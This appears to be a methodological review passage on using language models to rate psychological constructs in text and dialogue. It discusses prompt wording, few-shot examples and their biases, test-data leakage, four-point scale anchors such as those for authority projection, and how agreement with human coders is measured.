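Anglin and colleagues used F1 to measure how much the wording of a prompt matters. They worked with written texts, not dialogue. The three constructs were gratitude, positive meaning making (which they define as reporting a positive change that resulted from a negative event) and negative core beliefs. For gratitude, they used 800 Reddit posts, half of which contained the construct. For each of the other two, they used about 800 pieces of personal writing by women aged 21 to 30 with a history of mental health diagnoses. About a quarter of these pieces contained the construct.

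The team split each codebook into parts and wrote several versions of every part. For negative core beliefs, they wrote four descriptions of the context (one of them blank), four statements of the task, four definitions and 15 rules. To build each of 50 prompts, a program randomly drew one context, one task, one definition and a selection of the rules. The researchers call this combinatorial empirical prompting.

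They then divided the writers into three groups of equal size. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 labelled the first group's texts, the training data, with all 50 prompts, and the researchers kept the prompts with the highest and lowest F1. They used the second group, the development data, to compare these prompts and to test additions to them. They saved the third group, the test data, for a final check. The development results were as follows:

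| Construct | Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Best prompt with selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gratitude | Llama 3.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Meaning making | GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Meaning making | Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Negative core beliefs | GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Negative core beliefs | Llama 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

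Anglin and colleagues found an average gap of 0.17 between the worst and best prompts (the rounded scores in the table give slightly less). The gap was widest for negative core beliefs, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.55 with the worst prompt and 0.83 with the best. All 50 prompts came from the same codebook, and even the worst might well have passed another researcher's review.

The gap overstates what a typical researcher would gain, because few would start with the worst of 50 prompts. The best prompt did noticeably better than the median prompt in five of the six combinations of construct and model, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The development data contained only 65 texts that expressed a negative core belief, so the study could detect only large effects.

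Labelled examples came next in importance. The researchers tried 50 random sets of four to ten examples and kept the set that worked best on the training data. Adding that set raised the scores of the best prompts by 0.03 on average. It helped weak prompts more, raising the score of GPT-5.4's worst prompt for negative core beliefs from 0.55 to 0.81. But many of the 50 sets lowered the score.

Three popular techniques then made almost no difference on average. A persona, such as "You are an expert annotator", raised F1 by 0.01. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for reasoning before the answer, slightly lowered F1, as did explanations placed after the answer in each example. The effects on individual prompts were sometimes large. Explanations raised the F1 of GPT-5.4's best prompt for negative core beliefs from 0.86 to 0.91, while adding worked reasoning to the examples in its worst prompt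 lowered F1 from 0.81 to 0.45. The team had switched off GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning for these tests. Switching it on didn't help in a trial on 70 texts, where F1 was 0.89 without reasoning and 0.86 at the medium setting.

### Strict rules and lenient rules

One rule for negative core beliefs is that negative statements about particular individuals or "some people" do not count, because the belief has to cover many people or a large group. GPT-5.4's precision was 0.11 higher on average with prompts that included this rule than with prompts without it, but its recall was 0.13 lower, and F1 hardly changed. The rule screened out complaints about a single ex-partner, for example, but it also led the model to reject texts in which the coders had found a general belief.

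The same thing happens in the invented table if a stricter rule reduces the model's yes answers from 30 to 22, of which 17 are right. Precision rises from 0.67 to 0.77, recall drops from 0.80 to 0.68, and F1 barely changes, from 0.73 to 0.72.

Of the 71 prompt parts that Anglin and colleagues examined, only three raised both precision and recall, and only by 0.01. Most made the model either stricter or more lenient. For instance, a rule that counts fear of showing emotions as evidence of a negative core belief raised recall by 0.11 and lowered precision by 0.10. These figures are averages over prompts that also differed in other ways, so they might not show the benefit of a rule that helps only in combination with another.

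This probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.4's best and worst prompts for negative core beliefs. Both contain the rule about generalised beliefs and another strict rule that discounts conditional statements such as "I think I am weak if I show emotions". The worst prompt adds a demanding definition and a third strict rule, about people who say they struggle to trust others. The best prompt balances the strict rules with lenient ones, including one that accepts an unstated belief if the evidence for it is strong. A researcher who adds an exclusion after every false positive could end up with something like the worst prompt, even if each rule is reasonable on its own.

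Other changes to a prompt can make a model stricter or more lenient. Pita cites a study of moral language in which a model found the category "authority" 96% more often than human coders did. After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the model found authority in the same texts 38% less often than the coders did.

### An early test in counselling dialogue

Li and colleagues tested fuller definitions on real conversations. They started from the observer-rated short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, a standard 12-item questionnaire about shared goals, agreement on how to reach them, and the bond between counsellor and client. Observers score each item from 1 to 5. The team collected 859 text-based counselling sessions, and three raters scored 79 of them, involving four counsellors and eight clients. The average of the three scores served as the human reference.

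The models rated the same sessions with three kinds of prompt. One gave only the item. Another added the same general guidelines to every item, running from "substantial evidence against" to "substantial evidence for". The most detailed described what each score looks like for that particular item. In a further condition, the models also had to cite evidence from the session before scoring. The table shows the correlation with the human reference, averaged over the 12 items:

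| Model | Item only | General guidelines | Detailed guidelines | Detailed guidelines and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

General guidelines helped only GLM-4, while detailed guidelines helped all three models, though GLM-4 gained little. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.61% from general to detailed guidelines, but that figure appears to include ChatGPT, which they otherwise set aside because its scores varied too much between runs. Without ChatGPT, the average is about 16.5%. The best correlation, 0.50, is only moderate. The models are also old, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the size of the correlations.

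Some items got worse, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4, detailed guidelines raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.59 on whether the client believes the approach is right. But all three models did worse with detailed guidelines than with general ones on three other items, about the steps to take, the usefulness of the current activity and the client's confidence in the counsellor. Two of these items have faulty guidelines. The top score for agreement about steps should mean strong agreement, but the printed description is of a counsellor and client who clearly disagree. The top score for the usefulness of the activity repeats, almost word for word, the description for an item about goals. The guidelines for the client's confidence look sound, so mistakes like these can't explain the drop there. The two faulty items are still a reason to proofread a long rubric against the construct,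 item by item.

*Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a similar benefit in a study where GPT-4o graded answers to medical questions from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average error was 1.20 with the initial prompt, 0.94 after the developers added examples and 0.62 with scoring guidelines. The study used 94 sets of questions and answers and compared the model with a single reviewer.

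The counselling result is also hard to interpret because the three people who scored the sessions had helped to write the detailed guidelines that the model used. Higher correlations with their scores could mean that the model had become better at recognising a good alliance, or only better at imitating these three raters.

### Fitting the prompt to the coders

The same objection applies to any prompt that researchers choose because it matches human labels, since this favours whatever brings the model closer to the coders, including their mistakes. In Anglin and colleagues' Reddit data, coders labelled some posts as gratitude that only wished another user a happy birthday. GPT-5.4 did not, and it was probably right, because the dataset defines gratitude as a feeling of thankfulness and appreciation. A looser prompt that counted birthday wishes would have matched the coders' labels better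 but measured gratitude less well.

Researchers can test the chosen prompt on texts that played no part in choosing it. Between the development data and the test data, the final prompts' F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.92 for gratitude, and from 0.90 and 0.91 to 0.85 for the other two constructs. The drops are small enough to be chance, but some decline is normal when researchers choose the best of many prompts. Testing on held-out texts reveals a prompt that succeeded through luck or quirks of the training texts, but it can't reveal a habit that the coders applied to all the texts, because the test labels contain it too.

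Reading the disagreements between the model and the human coders can show how they applied a definition differently. Anglin and colleagues examined 15 disagreements for each construct. For meaning making, the model counted brief remarks such as "shown me that I can get through anything", while the coders wanted a more substantial reinterpretation of the bad experience. For negative core beliefs, the coders were more willing to infer a belief from behaviour, such as never sharing anything with others, while the model relied more on harsh statements about oneself. In each case, a researcher can go back to the theory and decide whether to change the prompt or the labels.

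Reading disagreements between the model and the coders doesn't reveal mistakes that both make. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both had taken negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Anglin and colleagues also read 15 agreements per construct, which may reveal a shared error if the reader doesn't make the same one.

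Pita proposes having the model answer each component question separately, with a quote, and then fitting a formula that combines the answers into a label. If the formula for care gave all the weight to the question about words for suffering, the researcher would know that the rater was responding to vocabulary. Pita has so far only outlined the method, and because the formula is fitted to human labels, it could pick up the coders' habits too. A more direct test would be to have a second team, with no contact with the first, learn the construct from the theory and label the test texts afresh. If the chosen prompt still did better than the other prompts on the new labels, the first team's habits could not fully explain its advantage.

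## Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

Researchers use the word "example" for three different parts of a prompt. Each could go into the prompt that rates how far Maya defers to the AI assistant:

| Kind of example | What it would add to Maya's prompt |
|---|---|
| Illustrative phrase | In the definition: such as "you know better than I do" |
| Scored excerpt | Priya asks whether to move flats. The assistant points out that the new one is nearer her work. She writes, "Good point, I'll move." Score: 0 |
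| Scored excerpt with a rationale | The same, followed by: Priya accepts an argument and makes the decision herself. |

Even a zero-shot prompt can include example phrases in its definition. These show what kind of wording counts, but not how to score a whole conversation. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), models rated how much trust, sociability and competence a social media post attributes to a person or group. The zero-shot prompt for competence lists "hitman", "viper" and "superman" as words associated with high competence. The list helps to show that competence here includes power and control, even in a villain, which few readers would guess from the word "competence". But a model could misuse the list by giving a high score to any post that contains "viper".

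A scored excerpt shows the model where a case falls on the scale. Priya's 0 shows that accepting a recommendation, as Maya does in turn 3, does not in itself count as deference. From the score alone, though, the model could infer that Priya got a 0 because she accepted an argument or because moving flats is a minor matter. The rationale rules out the second reason. Ayesh and colleagues' few-shot prompts also pair scores with rationales. In one example, a post asks believers in a god to leave a meeting so that it can continue "for the grown ups only". The post gets a 0 for trust because, according to the rationale, the insult concerns intellectual maturity rather than honesty.

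### What models pick up from examples

Scored examples also show the model the answer format and, whether or not the researcher intends it, how common each score is. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which replacing the examples' labels at random barely hurt performance. The examples mainly conveyed the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer. This suggests that examples may be a poor way to teach the boundary between two scores, which depends on correct labels. The finding may not hold for specialist constructs, where the model has less prior knowledge to use.

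*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tests how the mix of accepted and rejected examples in a prompt affects a small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The judge rated the same 200 answers with different sets of four scored examples in its prompt. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 58% when the prompt had one accepted and three rejected examples, and 86% when it had three accepted and one rejected. With the second mix, it accepted 66 answers that the humans had rejected and rejected only seven that they had accepted. A second dataset showed the same pattern.

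Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards acceptance, so extra accepted examples increased the bias while extra rejected ones only offset it. However, they tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with more acceptances also had a different mix of question types. In *BiasICL* (2025), a study of medical images, positive predictions rose almost in proportion to the share of positive examples, so the one-sided pattern may not be general. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions relied less on the majority label.

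For a rare construct, no mix of positive and negative examples is ideal. If 5% of conversations contain the construct, a random set of ten examples will have no positive cases about 60% of the time. A balanced set shows the model both labels but makes the construct look common. Ahmad and colleagues recommend a balanced set, partly because researchers tend to pick clear positive cases as examples.

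The order of the examples matters too. The same summary of earlier research describes cases where rearranging identical examples moved accuracy from near chance to near the best possible. Models can also copy surface features of the examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies how models learn to link labels to text length, and describes "copy bias", in which a model reuses words from the examples instead of learning the task. In Maya's prompt, the only example scored 3 contains "You're wiser than I am". Maya's "You know better than I do" is very similar, but she was talking about the tone of an email, so a model that matched the wording could score her too high.

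### Seven codes for psychological safety

Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without examples on 116 quotes from Stack Exchange's software engineering and project management forums. Human coders had given each quote one of seven codes for behaviour related to psychological safety, such as seeking help or admitting mistakes. Three models coded all the quotes ten times with each prompt. According to the study, the few-shot prompt had seven examples per code. The table shows the average kappa against the human codes and the number of quotes that each model coded as "sharing negative feedback", a code the human coders used four times.

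| Model | Kappa, no examples | Kappa, with examples | "Negative feedback", no examples | "Negative feedback", with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.392 | 0.426 | 19 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.332 | 0.331 | 19 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.403 | 0.437 | 21 | 21 |

All the average kappas lie between 0.33 and 0.44. The original coders didn't report a kappa among themselves, so it is hard to say how far the models fell short of a human coder. Claude Haiku's gain from examples was consistent across runs (p = 0.004), Gemini's similar gain could be chance (p = 0.084), and DeepSeek gained nothing. These p-values reflect variation between runs on the same quotes, so we can't infer from them whether Haiku would also gain on new quotes. Gemini's kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468 over its ten runs without examples, a spread three times as large as its average gain. If the study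 had run each prompt only once, it could have reported a large improvement or a decline.

Examples reduced the models' underuse of "expressing concerns". The human coders used this code for 50 quotes, while the models used it for 32 to 37 without examples and 37 to 43 with them. But the models continued to overuse "sharing negative feedback", which Alshaikh and colleagues attribute to associations the models already had. They also point out that the codes overlap, since a complaint about a colleague can be both a concern and negative feedback. The rare codes provide very little evidence either way, because one quote can change a model's accuracy on them considerably. Only three quotes were coded as admitting mistakes, four as sharing negative feedback, five as drawing attention to errors and five as seeking help.

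The printed prompts suggest a simpler reason why the examples didn't help more. Both prompts define psychological safety, but neither defines the seven codes. The printed few-shot prompt contains seven examples in total, one per code. The dataset couldn't have supplied seven examples of each code, because four codes have fewer than seven quotes. The example of "sharing negative feedback" describes someone who *received* harsh criticism in a code review, so a model could hardly learn a narrow sense of the code from it.

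The zero-shot prompt also includes several decision rules that the printed few-shot prompt lacks, such as a rule to choose "drawing attention to errors" whenever a quote mentions a bug. The examples in the printed few-shot prompt include the ID numbers and correct codes of quotes from the test set. Haiku's gain of 0.034 amounts to about three or four more correctly coded quotes out of 116, given how often it used each code, and it could have copied those codes from the examples. If the team ran the prompts as printed, the gain is weak evidence that examples help.

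### Examples on top of a full definition

*Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures* (Galatzer-Levy, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a much fuller prompt, which ten experts on veterans prepared for rating "transition stress", the strain of moving from military to civilian life. The experts met repeatedly to define the construct and describe the points of a five-point scale. They then independently rated 20 transcripts in which veterans described their transition, and the average of their ratings served as the human reference.

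Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the transcripts using the definition and the scale, with zero to five examples. Each example was a complete transcript with the experts' average rating and three of their explanations. The team removed example transcripts from the set to be rated, so prompts with more examples were tested on fewer transcripts. ICC(A,k) describes averaged ratings and is higher than ICC(A,1).

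| Examples | Transcripts rated | ICC(A,k) | Average error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.954 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.957 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.949 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.867 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.899 | 0.68 |

One example made almost no difference, and three or five made agreement worse. Part of the fall in the ICC could come from removing the example transcripts from the test set. The first two had average ratings of 4.9 and 1.0, and without such extreme cases the ICC would be lower even if the errors stayed the same. But this can't explain the larger errors. The errors add up to about 9.8 points on all 20 transcripts without examples and about 10.2 points on only 15 transcripts with five examples, so the model must have done worse on those 15. The reason is unclear, and the team tried only one set of examples of each size. They used the zero-shot prompt for the full sample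 of 106 veterans.

Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, added definitions and examples to their prompts in steps. They used 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether a piece of code had a security flaw. Four annotators had divided up the comments and marked which of nine codes applied to each, such as naming a variable or expressing uncertainty. Each of four models then replaced each annotator in turn.

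| What the prompt contained | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Names of the codes | 0.37 |
| Definitions, with an example for each code | 0.42 |
| The other annotators' labels on their own comments | 0.35 |
| Pairs of similar comments with opposite labels, explained | 0.42 |

The third prompt gave the models roughly 200 labelled comments, and average agreement fell below its level with names alone. The fourth explained individual boundaries, for instance that "I think it had something to do with inv and debug" names variables, while a remark about having little experience with C does not. This brought agreement back to 0.42. The first improvement, from names to definitions, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

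Agreement differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The other annotators' labels improved Qwen3-Max's agreement but worsened GPT-5's. After receiving them, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable, whether or not it did. With the final prompt, average kappa ranged from 0.26 for GPT-5 to 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. These codes are more technical than most psychological constructs, but the result is a reason not to paste a large set of coded transcripts into a prompt and expect the model to infer the rules.

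### A drift towards neutral

Ayesh and colleagues' few-shot prompts combine full definitions with five to nine scored posts and their rationales. The dataset has 1,633 pairs, each matching a post with a target, such as Hillary Clinton or religious people. Between four and seven people rated each pair from −3 to +3 on each dimension, and their average rating served as the human reference. Six models chose from either seven labels or three (low, neutral and high).

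With three labels, adding examples to the prompt lowered accuracy in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dimension. GPT-4o's accuracy on trust fell from 0.86 to 0.77. With seven labels, gains were about as common as losses. Several of the largest gains were on competence, where Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.35 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.09 to 0.22, although GPT-4o's fell from 0.34 to 0.24. Human annotators also agreed least on competence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, compared with 0.60 for trust. Examples may have helped the weaker models with the unusual definition of competence, but none of these models had high accuracy on it even with examples.

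Ayesh and colleagues read 102 cases in which a few-shot answer from GPT-4o or Qwen2.5 differed substantially from both the human label and the same model's zero-shot answer. The wrong answer was usually "neutral", including in 32 of GPT-4o's 39 cases. They report that, when given examples, the models took sarcasm literally and reacted more to surface cues such as capital letters and exclamation marks.

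The mix of examples may have contributed to the drop. The prompts with three labels had five examples covering all the labels, so at least 20% of the examples were neutral, while the human averages were neutral for only 5% to 10% of the posts, depending on the dimension. The few-shot prompt for trust also limits the model's justification to one sentence, while the zero-shot prompt doesn't, so some of the drop could come from shorter reasoning.

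### Choosing examples without leaking the answers

Examples are most likely to help when the definition is weak or when specialists draw a boundary that a general reader would not. This fits the larger gains that Anglin and colleagues saw with their weak prompts. Still, it makes sense to rewrite a weak definition before adding examples, because a written rule can cover cases that resemble none of the examples, and other researchers can read and challenge it.

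The examples should resemble the texts to be rated. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added three examples (one high, one medium and one low) and some background to prompts for scoring essays. GPT-4o's rankings moved closer to the human ones on all 13 combinations of essay question and criterion, while the results for Llama 3.1 70B were mixed. On a second task, judging whether a model's output had followed instructions, neither model improved significantly. Huynh and colleagues note that the sample essays answered the same question as the essays being scored, while the examples for the second task came with different scoring questions. By the same reasoning, excerpts from counselling sessions may be poor examples for a prompt that rates conversations with a chatbot.

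Anglin and colleagues chose their examples without leaking test data. They drew their sets of examples from a pool of 30 training texts, 15 with the construct and 15 without, and compared the sets only on training texts outside that pool. Because they had split the data by writer, no example came from a writer in the test data. The equivalent for dialogue is to keep all of a client's sessions out of the test data if any of them supplies an example, because people repeat their stories and turns of phrase.

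A comparison with a zero-shot prompt must also test both prompts on the same conversations. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues could have done this by choosing their five examples from outside the 20 transcripts, or by excluding the five they used from the test set in every condition. The comparison also needs more than one set of examples. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, the share of accepted answers ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example the prompt contained, although the example could also affect the answers the judge had to assess. Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing at least four sets and reporting the average and the spread.

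Maya's prompt has examples only for scores of 0 and 3, so the most useful additions would be examples that score 1 and 2, with a reason for each score. These examples can't come from Maya's own conversation if the researcher wants to test the prompt on that conversation. Invented examples like Priya's can't leak test data, but they are usually tidier than real conversations, where a person may accept an argument in one message and ask the assistant to decide in the next.

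## Four-point scales and their anchors

Maya's prompt rates deference from 0 to 3. An LLM rater could just as easily return a number from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. The main reason to use four levels is that a researcher can write a description, or anchor, for each one. Hardly anyone would write 101 anchors, so a scale from 0 to 100 usually leaves the difference between a 62 and a 67 undefined.

Four is also an even number, so the scale has no midpoint, like the 3 in Nagao and colleagues' personality prompt, for unclear cases. With levels from 0 to 3, the rater has to choose between 1 and 2, which usually means choosing between weak and clear signs of the construct. This suits a researcher who plans to divide the conversations into two groups, because the dividing line falls between two described levels. But forcing a choice doesn't give the rater more evidence, and if a transcript supports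 two readings, as Maya's third turn does, a score of 1 or 2 hides the doubt.

### The anchors for authority projection

Sharma and colleagues used four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe) for each of seven constructs in their study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Three of the constructs are kinds of "disempowerment potential": the AI could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on their values. The other four are "amplifying factors" that may make disempowerment more likely. They are authority projection, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and vulnerability. These are the anchors for authority projection, in shortened form:

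| Score | Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | As a tool or a peer, whose suggestions the user can reject | "That's an interesting take, but I disagree." |
| 1 | Mild | Occasionally as an authority in a particular field | "You're the expert on this" |
| 2 | Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than the user | "You're always right about these things", with similar remarks over six messages |
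| 3 | Severe | As a master, parent or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

The level of a remark depends on its wording, but also on how often the user talks this way and about how much of their life. In their summary of the scale, Sharma and colleagues use "you know better than me" to illustrate moderate, but in the full prompt they place a nearly identical remark about nutrition under mild. The prompt therefore includes counting rules. Several such remarks in one message count as one instance, one or more instances in every five to ten messages is a high density, and fewer than one instance in 20 messages is generally not a pattern.

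The model also has to consider how much is at stake and whether the user pushes back, and the prompt discourages combining these factors by a rigid formula. Ratings can therefore differ between neighbouring levels. One user might call the AI "master" once in a long conversation about recipes, while another mildly defers to it 15 times about medication. The anchors describe typical cases in which strong language, high frequency and high stakes occur together, so they are less helpful when only some of these are present.

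The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help work out the boundaries between levels for the three kinds of potential. The model generated examples for a researcher to rate until it classified the boundary as clear enough. Other researchers could use the same procedure to find gaps in their anchors before rating real conversations.

### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mainly rate the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely contains enough evidence of the harm itself, which often depends on what the person values. Maya's transcript doesn't show whether she cares more about the salary or the choir. They draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes the patient's understanding of their own health. This creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

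The researchers looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting sending a message that the AI wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it. The potential for distorted beliefs was rated severe in 0.076% of conversations, but a severe rating doesn't mean that the user came to believe anything false.

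Authority projection is one step further from harm, because treating someone as an authority is often appropriate. The study found that moderate or severe potential mostly became more common as the level of each amplifying factor rose, as one would expect if the levels are in the right order. However, the same model rated both from the same transcripts, so a global impression of an unhealthy conversation, like the one Lin suspects in ratings of depression, could produce the same pattern.

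### Absent, or impossible to judge

A score of 0 should mean that the rater looked for the construct and found it absent. But in some transcripts the construct has no chance to appear. Sharma and colleagues' anchor for no vulnerability describes a user in a stable state, with good judgement and adequate support. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet reveals nothing about whether they have adequate support. The anchor for the lowest level of dependence describes a user who functions normally without the AI, which a single conversation seldom shows.

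The scales for these constructs have no code for "cannot be judged". The prompts tell the model to rely on what is explicit in the transcript, so a lack of information usually leads to a rating of "none". This is reasonable for counting conversations that contain visible signs of vulnerability, but a rating of "none" does not show that the user was doing well.

Even when raters can express doubt, that information can be lost when their labels are combined into one score. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) used a public dataset of online comments that up to ten people had each labelled "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". These four options don't form a four-point scale, because "hard to say" isn't an amount of toxicity. The dataset's overall score is the share of people who chose one of the two toxic labels. A comment that everyone labelled "hard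 to say" would therefore get a 0, the same as a comment that everyone labelled "not toxic".

A researcher can avoid this by keeping "cannot be judged" outside the scale. In Maya's JSON record, the score could be null, with a rationale explaining what was missing. The analysis would then leave these conversations out of the average and report how many there were. Null needs a narrow definition, or a model may use it for every difficult case, as it could have used the midpoint that the four-point scale removed. For deference, the model could return null only if the speaker faces no decision and receives no advice. The conversation about the boiling point of water would get null instead of 0, but Maya's ambiguous third turn would still need a score.

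### Screening and rating

Sharma and colleagues first screened the conversations with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to save the cost of rating them all with a large one. It removed conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 7.35% on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, further prompts had it look for signs of actual disempowerment. Finally, models summarised the behaviour at each level and described groups of similar summaries, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

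The screening step can miss cases. To check it, the team ran both steps on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screener removed 78.4% of them, including about 12% of those in which Opus found something moderate or severe. It missed mild cases more often. These error rates may not apply to the main sample, where the screener removed about 93% of conversations. They were also calculated by assuming that Opus's ratings were correct, so they don't count cases that both models would miss.

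### Within one level of the human label

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with human labels and report that over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-point scale, because "within one level" covers two of the four possible answers if the human chose an end of the scale and three if the human chose a middle level. A rater guessing at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time if the human labels were evenly spread.

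An uneven spread can make the figure even more flattering. Suppose that human raters label 100 transcripts and find 90 with none of the construct, 6 mild, 3 moderate and 1 severe. Two useless raters, each of which gives the same answer every time, would perform as follows:

| Answer to every transcript | Exact agreement | Within one level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" | 90% | 96% | 0 |
| "Mild" | 6% | 99% | 0 |

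The rater that always answers "none" is within one level of the correct rating on the 90 "none" transcripts and the 6 "mild" ones, but it misses every moderate or severe case. The rater that always answers "mild" does even better on this measure, although its exact rating is wrong for 94 transcripts. Kappa and weighted kappa are both 0 for these two raters because their answers don't depend on the transcript.

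The human labels in the actual study were probably less lopsided, because the researchers deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier version of the classifier had rated severe. One person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven constructs, giving 350 ratings. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Same level as the human | One level apart | Two or three levels apart |
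|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 260 (74.3%) | 77 (22.0%) | 13 (3.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 265 (75.7%) | 51 (14.6%) | 34 (9.7%) |

Sonnet matched the human's ratings slightly more often, but the team chose Opus because it made fewer large errors. This choice makes sense if calling a severe case "mild" is much worse than calling it "moderate". Exact agreement was highest for authority projection, attachment and dependence, and lower for the potential to distort actions.

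The appendix on validation doesn't give the distribution of the human labels, so kappa can't be calculated from these figures. If the labels were evenly spread over the four levels, 74.3% exact agreement would give a kappa of 0.66. If both the human and the model used "none" for 70% of the ratings and each other level for 10%, kappa would be 0.46. The second case is quite possible despite the extra severe conversations, because a conversation chosen for severe attachment may show no sign of five or six of the other constructs. There was also only one labeller, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

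The 95% figure understates how much errors of one level matter in this study, because Sharma and colleagues often combine moderate and severe into one group when they report how common disempowerment potential is. If Opus rates a mild case as moderate, the rating is within one level, but the conversation moves into the group that the researchers count as a concern. The 77 near misses could include many such cases or very few. Most conversations have none of these constructs, so even a low rate of false alarms could noticeably inflate the totals. A four-by-four table of human labels against model labels would settle most of these questions. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise estimates.

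### Finer scales

A finer scale can record differences that a four-point scale hides. Two counsellors may both be rated moderately empathic when one barely reaches that level and the other almost reaches the next. With only four points, a supervisor could not rank the two and could miss one's improvement over a few months. It is still unclear whether the finer distinctions in a model's ratings reflect real differences between conversations.

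Li and colleagues (not the team that rated counselling sessions) tested scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on each scale. The items included 25 from each of six benchmarks, which covered chatbot answers, summaries, moral choices, toxic language, truthfulness and sentence similarity. The table gives the ICC for absolute agreement within each panel, the ICC between the average human and average model scores, and the average distance between those two scores as a share of the scale.

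| Scale | Human panel | Model panel | Humans and models | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Humans and models agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale, but only slightly better than on 0 to 100. Three of the six models agreed with the humans better on 0 to 5 than on 0 to 100, two did worse, and one tied. All six did worse on 0 to 10 than on 0 to 5. But on the chatbot answers, which are the closest of these items to dialogue, agreement was highest on 0 to 10 (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5 and 0.470 for 0 to 100). That reversal could be chance, since there were only 25 items from each benchmark.

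The experiment also doesn't show that fewer levels are better, because it compared the ranges of the scales rather than how many levels they had. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so someone using 0 to 5 could give a 3.7. None of the ranges had four points.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a small advantage for finer scales. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for ratings from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and 0.55 for whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3. Part of the difference has little to do with fineness, because the models rated toxicity too high on the scale from −3 to 3, probably taking 0 to mean "neutral" rather than "halfway to very toxic". The human reference was also an average of ratings from 10 or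 15 people, so it could be a value such as 2.4, which a rater limited to whole numbers can't match.

Jo and colleagues had five models rate political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points. They converted all the scores to a common range and divided it into low, middle and high thirds. On average, changing only the number of points moved 18% of texts into a different third. Adding a rubric with several dimensions of the construct barely changed this. They advise researchers to check their main findings on at least one other scale, and to use the lowest point for absence when a construct runs from nothing to a lot. The levels from none to severe follow the second recommendation. All the scales in the experiment had a midpoint, so it didn't test what happens without one.

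The best scale may also depend on the model and the task. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of dataset and small open model, and each range performed best at least once. A brief search found no studies that directly compare four-point scales with finer ones for LLM raters. Research on questionnaires filled in by people has included four-point scales, but Jo and colleagues describe the findings on whether more points are better as inconclusive. The case for four levels therefore rests on how easily people can describe and check them. A researcher would need to test them on labelled conversations to find out whether they also make the scores more accurate.

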